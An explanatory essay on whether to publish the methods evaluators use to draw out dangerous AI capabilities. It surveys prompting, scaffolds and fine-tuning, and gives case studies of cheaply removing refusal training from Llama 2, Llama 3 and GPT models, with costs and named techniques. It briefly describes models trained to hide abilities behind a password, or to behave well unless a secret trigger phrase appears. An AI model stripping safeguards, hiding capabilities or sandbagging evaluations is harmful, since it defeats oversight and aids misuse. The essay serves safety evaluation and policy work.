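# Publishing the Methods Used to Draw Out Dangerous AI Capabilities: Risks and Trade-offs

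## What evaluators do to draw out a capability, and why describing it may be risky

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help someone cause severe harm, such as breaking into protected computer networks or giving usable advice on making a weapon. Companies that build large AI models run these tests on their own systems, and outside auditors and researchers run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, what safeguards to put around it and how tightly to guard its weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. To get a meaningful result, evaluators usually have to work on the model first, by stopping it from declining requests, training it further, building software around it or finding better ways of asking. A full account of that work helps other scientists check the result, but it may also help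 someone who wants to use the same capability in an attack.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) argued for such tests when very few existed. The capabilities it proposes testing for include cyber-offence, persuasion, weapons acquisition and "self-proliferation", which covers a model breaking out of the computer environment it runs in. The paper separates what a model can do from whether it tends to do harm unprompted. The publication problem mostly concerns what a model can do, since a human attacker supplies the intent.

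Evaluators nearly always test a stand-in for the harm itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, describes the procedure. The developer first sets a capability threshold, a level at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm. It then picks "proxy tasks" that should track that ability: multiple-choice questions, open questions marked by people, practical tasks that the model attempts step by step, or trials in which volunteers try something difficult with the model's help. It would be unethical to test whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with AI assistance, so an evaluator may instead check whether the model can help an amateur pass a written test on part of the process. If the model does badly, the developer can argue that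 it lacks the ability and that costly safeguards are unnecessary, but this argument is weak if the evaluator made little effort to get the model to do well.

### Why a plain test understates a model

A low score can mean that the model lacks the skill, but it can also mean that the model refused to answer, that it lacked a web browser the task required, or that the evaluator asked the question badly. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, therefore measures hazardous knowledge, refusal and the harmfulness of the answers separately. A knowledge score alone overstates the risk from a model that refuses to share that knowledge, and a refusal rate alone can understate the risk if the model declines most requests but answers a few in usable detail.

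Elicitation is any technique that gets a model to show more of what it can do. METR (2024), a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published example guidelines for it. The evaluator gives the model some basic extra training and suitable tools, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily further work could fix them. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has little to do with the model's underlying ability and would go away with a little more training, a better program or a bug fix. Most of METR's examples are mundane. The test software may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may reply that, as a language model, it cannot use the internet when it can. The model may also complete part of the job and suggest that someone else finish the rest, which METR lists under "laziness". Ethical refusals also count as spurious, because a little extra training would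 probably remove them.

Other failures are "real", such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept and no obvious fix exists. Some failures fall in between and involve trade-offs, where a correction that helps on one task may hurt on another. METR advises evaluators to fix every spurious failure or count the run as a success, and to let a real failure stand if a good-faith attempt to fix it has not worked. METR says this sorting is based on experience. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it calls its recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses".

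There is firmer evidence that the gap can be large. Shah and colleagues cite 2024 work by Glazunov and Brand that raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times through additions that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a METR finding that differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain multi-step tasks.

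In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was there when they tried to recover it without the password. Better prompting recovered the hidden knowledge on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction. On programming tasks, where the team had trained the models to resist elicitation more strongly, only further training worked. An evaluator who had tried only prompts on those tasks would have wrongly reported that the skill was missing. Because these models were trained to hide abilities, the experiment gives little idea of how much an ordinary model hides. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, acknowledges that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

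### The four ingredients

Prompting, the lightest form of elicitation, means choosing the words and examples that go into the model without changing the model itself. For example, a model may give the wrong answer if a tester asks only for the arrival time in a puzzle about a train journey with four changes, but it may get the answer right if the tester asks it to write out each leg first. Researchers call this chain-of-thought prompting. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed how much the technique could improve its performance.

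A scaffold, also called a harness, is the program around a model that lets it act in steps, use tools and keep track of a task, again without changing anything inside the model. A model on its own would be bad at adding up three hundred scanned receipts, because they may be more than it can take in at once and the task requires reliable arithmetic. A scaffold can give it ten receipts at a time, provide a calculator and save the running total to a file.

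Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Fine-tuning meant to make the model better at something is usually called capability fine-tuning. For example, a model that writes passable verse but gets the rhyme scheme of a sonnet wrong might improve after training on a few thousand sonnets with the rhymes marked. It is hard to say whether such training uncovers an ability or adds one. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), guidance for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, defines elicitation as technical work to enhance a model systematically so that testers can measure the full range of what it can likely attain. This definition doesn't distinguish between uncovering an ability and adding one.

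Finally, refusal removal means changing a model so that it stops declining harmful requests. Developers train many public models to decline some requests, and this training sometimes makes them decline harmless ones too. A model might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program on an office computer because of the word "kill". With its refusals removed, it gives the answer, which it was capable of giving all along. Evaluators also remove refusals when the questions really are hazardous.

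The result is a helpful-only model, a version that was never trained to refuse or has had that training undone. A developer can keep such a version in-house, but an outsider generally has to undo the training, which is far easier with access to the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, change them and run the result, and the developer cannot recall the model.

Evaluators combine these techniques freely and differ in how much they report. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers, using one leading model from each. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using tools, scaffolds, prompting and repeated or longer attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI also reported using helpful-only versions. OpenAI did not specify which techniques it had used in which tests. The institute found no mention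 of elicitation for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

### A good evaluation resembles a good attack

There is always another way to improve a model's score, so evaluators need a rule for when to stop. Under Shah and colleagues' rule, the score should represent what the model can do after about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would carry out.

They argue that if someone steals a model, or its developer releases the weights, fine-tuning can easily remove the safeguards, so a test that leaves them in place is weak evidence about the worst case. Even users with no special access keep finding new techniques, and a developer that has tried few of them may discover after release that its safeguards were too weak. Finally, they argue that active elicitation makes test results easier to trust, because it is harder to tweak a model so that it fails the test while keeping the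 ability.

Others have reached a similar standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code of Practice requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the developer as replacing an untrusted person with a "bounding adversary" who is at least as dangerous. In a document from the same month as its guidelines, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin, since the developer or malicious or reckless outsiders may later increase the model's capabilities, particularly if those outsiders have stolen the weights.

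Evaluators who meet the standard have deliberately done much of what an attacker would do, often with more skill. They started with a model that refused a task or did it badly and ended with one that does it well. The central conflict is that the more closely evaluators imitate an attacker, the more their written method would help a real one. A careless evaluation reveals little that an attacker could use, but it also provides little evidence of what the model can do.

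The resemblance has limits that matter when judging a particular publication. An evaluator stops at the proxy task. An attacker who reproduces the work gets a more capable or more compliant model but must still carry out the attack, which for a biological weapon includes laboratory work that prompting cannot do. Evaluators may also have access that attackers lack. If a developer tested a helpful-only version of a closed model, publishing an account of the tests does not give outsiders that version, whereas any reader can download an open-weight model described in such an account.

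Evaluators also have to decide how closely to match an attacker's effort. Shah and colleagues consider asking them to put in more effort than a threat actor would, but reject this as probably too conservative and a poor use of time. They leave open how much effort is appropriate. An evaluator who does more than an attacker would, out of caution, will sometimes end up with a method that no attacker has yet.

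Keeping methods secret also has drawbacks. *Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities, without an account of the elicitation behind it, is a claim about only one testing configuration. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one developer at 75% for showing that its elicitation is thorough enough to match likely attackers, and asks for more detail, such as the computing power used for fine-tuning. METR wants evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have a second team try to find one. The second team can avoid much duplicated work if it sees what the first one did. How much of this detail a published report on chemical or biological tests should include is a separate dispute.

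### Four kinds of hazardous information

An information hazard is a risk from spreading true information. Shevlane and colleagues applied the idea to evaluations in 2023. They warned that the field might spread dangerous capabilities, or speed up their development, by testing for them and sharing the materials. They named four kinds of information that need careful handling: results, evaluation datasets, elicitation techniques and trained models.

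Results can do harm by showing that something is possible. A striking score might prompt a government to invest in a new weapons programme, and the paper recalls the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it could be made. Datasets are dual-use because questions and tasks that measure a dangerous skill can also serve as training material for it. Elicitation techniques (in the paper, both prompting and fine-tuning) could work for a bad actor on similar models.

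Shevlane and colleagues distinguish between work on trained models that follows an off-the-shelf method and work original enough to count as a research contribution. They write that the original work may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment, and they compare it to gain-of-function research in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties to study those properties.

The paper also advises researchers to be especially cautious about sharing an elicitation technique if producing it relied on creativity, expert knowledge or time-consuming experimentation. A reader of the published method no longer has to supply these. If the technique needed none of them, a competent stranger could probably rediscover it, meaning work it out without having seen it published. The paper's test is in effect a rough estimate of how hard rediscovery would be.

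The test is rough. The paper offers no scale and does not settle who should judge, and people who have spent months with a method are badly placed to say how obvious it is. Chain-of-thought prompting shows why this is hard to judge. It costs almost nothing to use and can be described in a sentence, so it looks safe to share if expense is the measure. Yet the field took many months to see what it could do for GPT-3, which suggests that having the idea was the hard part. The test also measures only the effort that went into a technique, so a month of experiments on writing persuasive spam would count the same as a month on pathogens. Anyone applying the test has to weigh the severity of the harm separately.

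### Five levels of disclosure

"Publishing the method" can mean very different things. An author who has drawn out a capability can disclose that the method worked, what kind of method it was, its cost and conditions, the recipe, or the artifact. A recipe is a description complete enough for a competent reader to reproduce the result. An artifact is a working object, such as changed weights, a training set or runnable code, that people can use without understanding the method.

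In an invented example, a company sells a homework-help model that it has trained to decline newspaper crosswords. As sold, the model solves 2% of them. After some work, a tester gets it to solve 70%.

| Level | What the tester publishes | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| That it worked | The model solved 70% of the crosswords after elicitation, against 2% as sold | Confidence that the goal is within reach and worth some effort |
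| Kind of method | The tester removed refusals, fine-tuned the model on solved clues and added a scaffold that checks word lengths | A direction to work in, and fewer dead ends |
| Cost and conditions | One person needed three weeks and $500 of rented computing; the method requires the weights and failed on a smaller model | A basis for deciding whether the attempt is affordable, and which model to choose |
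| Recipe | The choice of training clues, the settings, the design of the scaffold and the order of the steps | The 70% result without the three weeks of trial and error, for a reader with the skill and the $500 |
| Artifact | The altered model, ready to download | The 70% result the same afternoon, with no knowledge of how it came about |

How much a reader gains from each step depends on their training. Someone with the right training can do a good deal with a recipe because it spares them the failed attempts, which usually take most of the time, while someone without it may make no progress until the artifact is released. Cost and conditions particularly interest policymakers, who need to know whether a dangerous result costs $500 or $5 million to reach, but that information is also useful to an attacker.

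The hazards in the 2023 paper fit roughly onto this scale. Its "results" correspond to disclosing that the elicitation worked. Its "elicitation techniques" could mean anything from the kind of method to the full recipe, so a warning to be careful with them gives evaluators little help in deciding how much detail to publish. Datasets and trained models are both artifacts, but a reader who has only the dataset still has to train a model.

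For very simple methods, the levels of disclosure are hard to separate. Naming chain-of-thought prompting, for example, gives a reader most of the recipe, whereas an author who fine-tuned a model on thousands of chosen examples can name fine-tuning as the method without revealing much. Authors also don't have to disclose the levels in order. They can put altered weights online with no explanation, which releases an artifact without a recipe, or they can publish an outline and withhold the fine-tuned model, as OpenAI did after testing its open-weight gpt-oss models.

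Evaluators can also choose who sees the details of their methods. The European Commission's Code requires developers to make their evaluations reproducible, but publication is only one way of showing this. They can instead securely release adequate detail on their data, code and elicitation techniques to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI. The crossword tester could likewise give the regulator the full method and publish only the 70% result and the kind of method that produced it.

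## Removing refusals from Llama models: methods withheld in 2023, published in 2024

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of open-weight language models that included chat versions trained to decline harmful requests. The technical paper, *Llama 2* (2023), describes three kinds of safety training. Meta trained the models on examples of safe answers to hostile prompts, rewarded them for answers that a separate scoring model judged safe, and had them imitate the answers they gave when told to be safe and responsible. By the end of October, several research teams had shown that anyone who downloaded the weights could undo this training for less than $200. The teams published very different amounts of detail about their methods. Palisade Research withheld most of its method in 2023 but disclosed more in 2024.

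### Less than $200 and one processor

In October 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, all at Palisade, published *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using a single GPU and spending less than $200 for each model.

They measured the effect with their own test of 783 harmful requests in seven categories, including hacking, weapons and harassment. An existing test, AdvBench, has 520 such requests, but they found it repetitive, with 24 variations on a single question about bombs. It also lacked requests about large-scale dangers such as biological weapons.

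In the October 2023 text, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 618 of the 783 requests and the fine-tuned model refused 3. A person who read all the answers found one more refusal. The May 2024 revision by Lermen and colleagues gives 744 refusals for the original model and 5 for the fine-tuned one. In both versions, a program counted refusals by searching the answers for stock phrases, so the totals depend partly on which phrases it searched for. Both totals for the fine-tuned model are below 1% of the requests. For the revision, the researchers also tested 103 requests about copyright, which raised the fine-tuned model's overall refusal rate to 1.9%.

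The model was as capable as before, so an attacker would not have to accept a worse model to get a more compliant one. Its score on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects, went from 62% to 63%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, went from 82% to 83%.

A model that no longer refuses can still only provide information it has learned. In their revision, the authors described the misuse risk from models of the time as limited and said they were mainly worried about later ones. A simple prompting trick, with no training, could also get past the safeguards, reducing the original models' refusal rate on AdvBench to between 30% and 50%. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the remaining refusals, and the user didn't have to find a trick that worked.

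### What the authors disclosed and what they kept

Lermen and colleagues considered two ways their experiment could do harm. Someone might obtain the altered model and use it, which they called direct misuse, or repeat the work and use the resulting model, which they called misuse via replication.

Palisade gave the altered weights to nobody outside its research group, to guard against direct misuse, and took standard precautions against theft. It considered the remaining risk low, partly because the harm from a leak depends on what else an attacker could get. During the research, other developers had released versions of Llama 2 that would help with malicious tasks. Those versions refused slightly more often than Palisade's but answered most of the harmful requests.

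The authors withheld their training data and exact methods to guard against replication. They believed "the basic concept, cost, and results" would be enough to convince readers, and they acknowledged that the paper might inspire others to recreate the work. The 2024 revision still withholds the data and methods but leaves out this acknowledgement and most of the reasoning.

The paper reaches the third level on the five-level scale of disclosure. It shows that refusal removal worked on the largest Llama 2 model and names the type of technique used, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on. It also gives the price, the hardware and the range of model sizes. The authors kept the recipe and the artifact private, but they offered their list of harmful requests to people who asked for it and printed some of the altered model's answers.

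The paper's purpose explains much of this choice. The authors wanted developers to test what fine-tuning can do to a model before releasing its weights. The low price was their main evidence that such tests were needed, so they could hardly have withheld it, even though it was also useful to attackers. Publishing the training data would have added little to their argument.

### Four other papers that autumn

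A complete procedure was already public by 4 October 2023, when *Shadow Alignment* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that 100 training examples and one hour on a GPU were enough to subvert chat models. The researchers tested eight models from five organisations, including two versions of Llama 2. On 200 harmful questions kept out of the training data, the original models gave forbidden answers at most 25.5% of the time, and the two Llama 2 models never did. After fine-tuning, all eight gave them at least 98% of the time. The training examples were in English, but the effect carried over to French and Chinese.

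Yang and colleagues published the whole procedure, including how they built their training data and which settings they used. In their ethics statement, they concede a notable risk of misuse, and they don't mention holding anything back there. They argue that open discussion encourages people to develop defences, and that without it malicious users could exploit the weakness in secret. They support open-weight releases and describe their work as an effort to make them safer.

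A day later, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that the problem extended to hosted models, which customers use over the internet without holding the weights. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo by uploading training examples. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20, and the share of test requests whose answers received the worst harmfulness score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With the smallest Llama 2 chat model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and 50 examples raised it to about 80%.

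They also found that customers could weaken the safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular public dataset raised the share from 5.5% to 31.8%.

In their ethics statement, Qi and colleagues promised to release their code, but not all the data needed to remove a model's safeguards. They argued that the code would make little difference to an attacker, since ordinary fine-tuning already damages those safeguards. They also withheld the realistic harmful requests from their own test and the models' raw answers, because some altered models had replied with what looked like real links to malicious websites. So that others could check the work, they added results on a public set of less practical harmful requests. But the paper prints one small training set in full, which gave readers most of what they needed to repeat that experiment. The policy mainly kept harmful requests and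 answers unpublished and did much less to hide the method.

The BadLlama project disclosed the least. Gade, Ladish and Lermen first described it in *unRLHF* on 12 October 2023, stating that they wanted to make a case against releasing model weights. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023), submitted on 31 October, gave fuller results for the 13-billion-parameter chat model. The team had again spent less than $200, and estimated that the computing for Meta's original training of that model cost about $553,000. The altered model refused 2% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 99% for the original. The team withheld the altered model's weights, the training data and the training method, citing concern about misuse.

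Gade and colleagues also pointed out that other developers were already distributing Llama 2 models without safeguards. In their comparison, the leading public model of this kind refused 13% of the AdvBench requests, and a contractor who ranked the answers to a second set of harmful requests found BadLlama significantly more helpful overall. Public alternatives limit the additional harm from releasing an altered model but do not eliminate it if the new model is better, so a leak of BadLlama would still have mattered.

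In November, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. OpenAI had taught GPT-4 to refuse harmful requests using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Fine-tuning on 340 examples, at an estimated cost of less than $245, raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 6.8% to 94.9% on a test of 59. The researchers did the work as part of a testing effort with OpenAI and reported their findings to the company. The paper explains the procedure in detail, and its ethics section does not discuss whether to withhold any of it.

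These dates make it doubtful that withholding the methods gave much protection. By the time Lermen and colleagues decided to keep their exact methods private, Yang and colleagues had already published a full procedure for smaller Llama 2 models in *Shadow Alignment*, which Lermen and colleagues cite. Yang and colleagues had left larger models for later because their hardware was limited. For an attacker, the main thing Lermen and colleagues added was that a well-known technique worked on the 70-billion-parameter model with one GPU, and they published that. A competent reader of both papers would have been missing little, and the similar results that appeared within weeks of each other suggest that others would have rediscovered the methods quickly anyway.

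A less competent reader still had to assemble suitable data and get the training to work, so withholding the methods probably stopped some people. The authors also lost little credibility by doing so, because other teams had reported similar results. The case for withholding the weights was stronger, because releasing them would have spared such a reader that work.

### Badllama 3 and the fall in cost

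On 1 July 2024, Palisade published a follow-up on Llama 3, Meta's next generation of open-weight models. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reported that standard fine-tuning removed the safeguards from the 8-billion-parameter model in 5 minutes on one GPU, for less than $0.50, and from the 70-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes, for less than $2.50. Newer techniques cut these times to about 1 minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger one. The smaller model's safeguards could also be removed in half an hour on a free cloud service.

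Volkov tested the resulting models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In the illegal activities category, the 70-billion-parameter model attempted an answer 6% of the time before the standard fine-tuning and 97% of the time afterwards. Volkov notes that this measure counts any attempt, so a model that produced nonsense could also score well. He thought the answers looked reasonably good and planned to measure their quality later.

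Most scores on general tests moved by less than three points, but the smaller model's score on one mathematics test fell from 76% to 68% after standard fine-tuning. The claim that removing refusals leaves ability intact is therefore a little too strong, though a loss of this size would not put off many attackers.

In the paper's best-known claim, Volkov says that better algorithms cut the computing needed for refusal removal from hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. (One GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour.) The direction is believable, but the 2022 figure is an extrapolation. Volkov started from Alpaca, a 2023 Stanford project that spent 24 GPU-hours training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. He scaled this up to a 65-billion-parameter model and got more than 200 GPU-hours, but nobody had spent that time removing refusals. The 2023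 figure comes from private communication about BadLlama, so Volkov directly measured only the 2024 figure.

Better algorithms account for only part of the fall in cost, because the models also became smaller. Volkov compares models with similar MMLU scores, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match an older one with 65 billion. If cost rises in proportion to size, as his extrapolation assumes, the smaller size alone explains roughly an eightfold reduction. This matters little to an attacker who wants a model of a given ability, but it means the cost of altering the largest models fell more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

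Between models of the same size, the 70-billion-parameter versions from each generation, the reported cost fell from less than $200 in October 2023 to less than $2.50 in July 2024. However, Lermen and colleagues included the cost of producing their training data, whereas Volkov reused existing data and counted only the computing. Preparing data can be the larger expense. Zhan and colleagues attribute about $180 of their roughly $243 total for GPT-4 to preparing the examples. Someone without existing data in 2024 would probably have spent more than $2.50, but still an amount that many individuals could afford.

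### What Palisade published in 2024

The 2024 paper discloses much more about technique than its predecessors. Volkov names three ways of removing refusals, explains the mathematics behind each, and identifies the software he used for the standard one. He also gives the approximate size and quality of the training sets from the two 2023 projects.

The change from 2023 was partial, because Palisade published the techniques and tools but still withheld both training sets, which Volkov calls "proprietary". The paper also offers no altered model for download. For one of the three techniques, Volkov tested altered weights that its developers had shared with him privately. His June 2024 summary of the project lists the release of reproducible evaluations among its contributions, and the July paper gives 12 August as the planned date for a version with open-source evaluations. Others can use such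 evaluations to check how often a model refuses, but they do not need them to remove the refusals.

| Work | Model altered | Reported cost | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 4 October 2023 | Eight open-weight models | 100 examples, one GPU-hour | Full procedure and settings | Nothing listed |
| Qi and colleagues, 5 October 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 | Less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Procedure, code, one small training set | Some data, raw answers |
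| Gade and colleagues, 31 October 2023 | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Less than $200 | Result, cost, general approach | Weights, data, method |
| Lermen and colleagues, October 2023 | Llama 2, up to 70 billion parameters | Less than $200 per model | Result, cost, family of technique | Weights, data, exact methods |
| Zhan and colleagues, November 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Less than $245 | Procedure and itemised costs | Not discussed |
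| Volkov, July 2024 | Llama 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Less than $2.50 | Result, cost, named techniques and tools | Training data |

Volkov gives no reason for disclosing more, and *Badllama 3* has no ethics or disclosure section. Only weeks earlier, Lermen and colleagues had still declined to publish their exact methods in the May 2024 revision of their paper. Volkov could reasonably have argued that naming his main technique gives attackers almost nothing new, since he describes it as the industry standard and notes that someone publicly released a high-quality version of the larger Llama 3 model without its safeguards after 20 days. But he uses these facts only to show how weak the safeguards are, so readers cannot tell whether he judged the risk of publishing to be small or did not consider it.

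The paper also notes that once someone has done the computing, the result fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone can add to their own copy of Llama 3 to remove its safeguards at once. Keeping the recipe private delays the first skilled person who could make and share such a file, but after that it makes little difference to unskilled users. Researchers have since released tools for studying models without their safeguards, including *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*.

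### Why telling the developer first works only for hosted models

Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication, and Zhan and colleagues also reported theirs to the company. The practice comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the company responsible and gives it time to prepare a fix. Users then have a chance to protect themselves before the details become public.

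This can work for a hosted model because the company keeps the weights and runs the fine-tuning service. It can reject suspicious training data, add examples of safe behaviour to whatever a customer uploads, test the fine-tuned model before making it available, or close the customer's account. Each change to the service applies to every later customer, including those who have read the published attack.

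Qi and colleagues tried several of these defences and found that they helped only in part. OpenAI's screening had flagged none of the 100 openly harmful examples in the researchers' largest attack. GPT-4, used as a judge, identified all 100 as harmful, which suggests that OpenAI could have screened more strictly, but GPT-4 missed a subtler set. When the researchers mixed 100 safe examples in with the harmful ones, the share of worst-scoring answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% for the original model. Testing a model after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behaviour, because the researchers were able to train a model to behave well unless a request contained a secret phrase.

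OpenAI acted on the reports. When Zhan and colleagues retried their method, the company was filtering some harmful prompts, which made the attack harder, but their own training examples still got through, according to the April 2024 revision of their paper. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023) similarly found that OpenAI's filter blocked openly harmful datasets for GPT-4 but let through other data that weakened the model's safeguards. Stanford HAI, a university institute that studies AI, warned in a January 2024 policy brief that no available mitigation was guaranteed to work.

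Even a partial fix makes a published method less useful to an attacker, because the company can keep improving its filters and a method that worked when the paper was written may fail a month later. Other scientists may then be unable to repeat the experiment, a drawback that Qi and colleagues foresaw and considered acceptable for the sake of safer models.

None of these defences protects weights that people have already downloaded. Gade and colleagues explain that a developer that releases weights can no longer screen the model's inputs or outputs, which leaves only the safety training. Meta could publish a more robust version of Llama 2, but anyone who wanted a model without refusals could keep using a copy downloaded in July 2023, and the same method would still work on it.

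Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue against open release of the most capable models, partly because of this difference. They note that a host can do things such as monitor use, update safeguards and revoke access after release, but the developer can do none of these things with a downloaded copy. They describe an attack through a hosted fine-tuning service as one that the provider can detect and reverse. Providers sometimes fail to detect such attacks, as happened with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but a provider that learns of an attack later can still respond.

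Telling Meta in advance could at most have influenced its later models. Yang and colleagues had proposed removing harmful text from the training data and building models that lose their abilities when someone fine-tunes them for harm. Lermen and colleagues doubted that either would be enough, because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and the second approach required a lot of computation and was unproven on general language models. Llama 3 had the same weakness as Llama 2. The disclosure statement by Lermen and colleagues does not mention any advance notice to Meta. They recommended that developers assess fine-tuning before releasing weights, while they can still withhold the model.

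Someone who breaks a hosted model can hold back the details until the company has improved its defences, then publish them at lower risk. A delay of a few months doesn't protect existing copies of an open-weight model, so the author has to assume the method will keep working on them when deciding how much detail to publish.

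## Tools for removing refusals released for research

In 2023, Palisade's researchers believed they could convince readers by describing the concept, cost and results of refusal removal without publishing the method. Other researchers have released working code so that readers could check a scientific finding or developers could run the same test on their own models. Runnable code is an artifact on the five-level scale of disclosure. Releasing it gives away less than releasing altered weights, because the user still has to find a model and the hardware to run it on. But the same code can work on many models, including some built after the code was released.

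### A discovery about refusal and how it spread

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depends on a single internal feature. Suppressing that feature largely stops a model from refusing. The paper is a work of interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. They submitted it on 17 June 2024 and released their code.

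Arditi and colleagues note in their ethics statement that people already knew how to remove refusals from open-weight models by fine-tuning. They concede that their technique makes this slightly easier, since it is simpler and can alter a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing, but they do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing model weights. They also expect misuse to become more dangerous as models improve, and argue that policymakers need a scientific consensus on how weak current safeguards are.

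The price supports their argument. Two weeks later, *Badllama 3* reported fine-tuning a model of that size for less than $2.50, so $5 was no saving. The technique's advantage is that it requires no further training, and therefore no collection of harmful requests with compliant answers. People could use it without the training data that Palisade had withheld, so publishing it weakened Palisade's precaution. The ethics statement mentions this difference from fine-tuning only as a sign of simplicity.

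People were also removing refusals before the paper came out. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use "uncensored" models, found 11,598 of them among more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The number of new uncensored models began to rise in April 2023, more than a year before Arditi and colleagues published.

Researchers took up the technique quickly. *Badllama 3* included it in July 2024, and other teams then revised the explanation of how it works. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many internal features can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that a model may still register a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing. Both results help explain how safeguards work, and were easier to reach because researchers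 could inspect the original method.

Hobbyists took longer to turn the technique into something anyone could use. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models and the applications built on them, dates the change to November 2025, about 17 months after the paper that introduced the technique. Before then, a user needed a working knowledge of how language models are built. An independent developer's automated tool reduced the job to a single command.

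### Measuring the safety gap

In July 2025, four researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, released a package for comparing a model with and without its safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between the two versions. These capabilities are the extent to which a model can and will give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests.

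Measuring this directly would require realistic dangerous requests with answers checked by experts. The researchers knew of no such collection and thought publishing one could be a serious security risk. They instead multiply the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge, by the share of openly dangerous requests that the model agrees to answer. For example, a model that gets 80% of the questions right but complies with only 5% of the requests scores 0.04. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 90%, it scores 0.72, and the safety gap is the difference, 0.68.

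The team tested five sizes of Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They removed refusals by fine-tuning and, except on the largest Llama model, by the technique from Arditi and colleagues. The main results concern biology questions and the Llama models:

- Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals made little difference to it.
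- The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while altered models complied with up to 95%.
- Most of the original models scored below 0.05 for effective dangerous capability, whatever their size. The 70-billion-parameter model was an exception because it complied more often from the start.

The gap widens with model size because refusals hide the larger models' greater knowledge. If two altered models both complied with 95% of requests, one with 55% accuracy would score 0.52 and one with 85% accuracy would score 0.81. With refusals in place, both could score near zero. A developer that tested only the released versions might conclude that a model with 405 billion parameters was no more dangerous than one with 1 billion. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern.

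The exact scores are less reliable than the pattern. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so a model that complied with every request and guessed at random would score about 0.25 without knowing anything. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their measure may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used to test their knowledge. Fine-tuning also usually lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, a loss that did not show up in the multiple-choice scores. The team studied only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive tampering.

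The researchers published all the code for removing refusals and testing the result. They also released small training sets for altering a model and 1,111 dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. They withheld the answers to those questions to avoid an information hazard, and the paper does not list altered models among its contributions.

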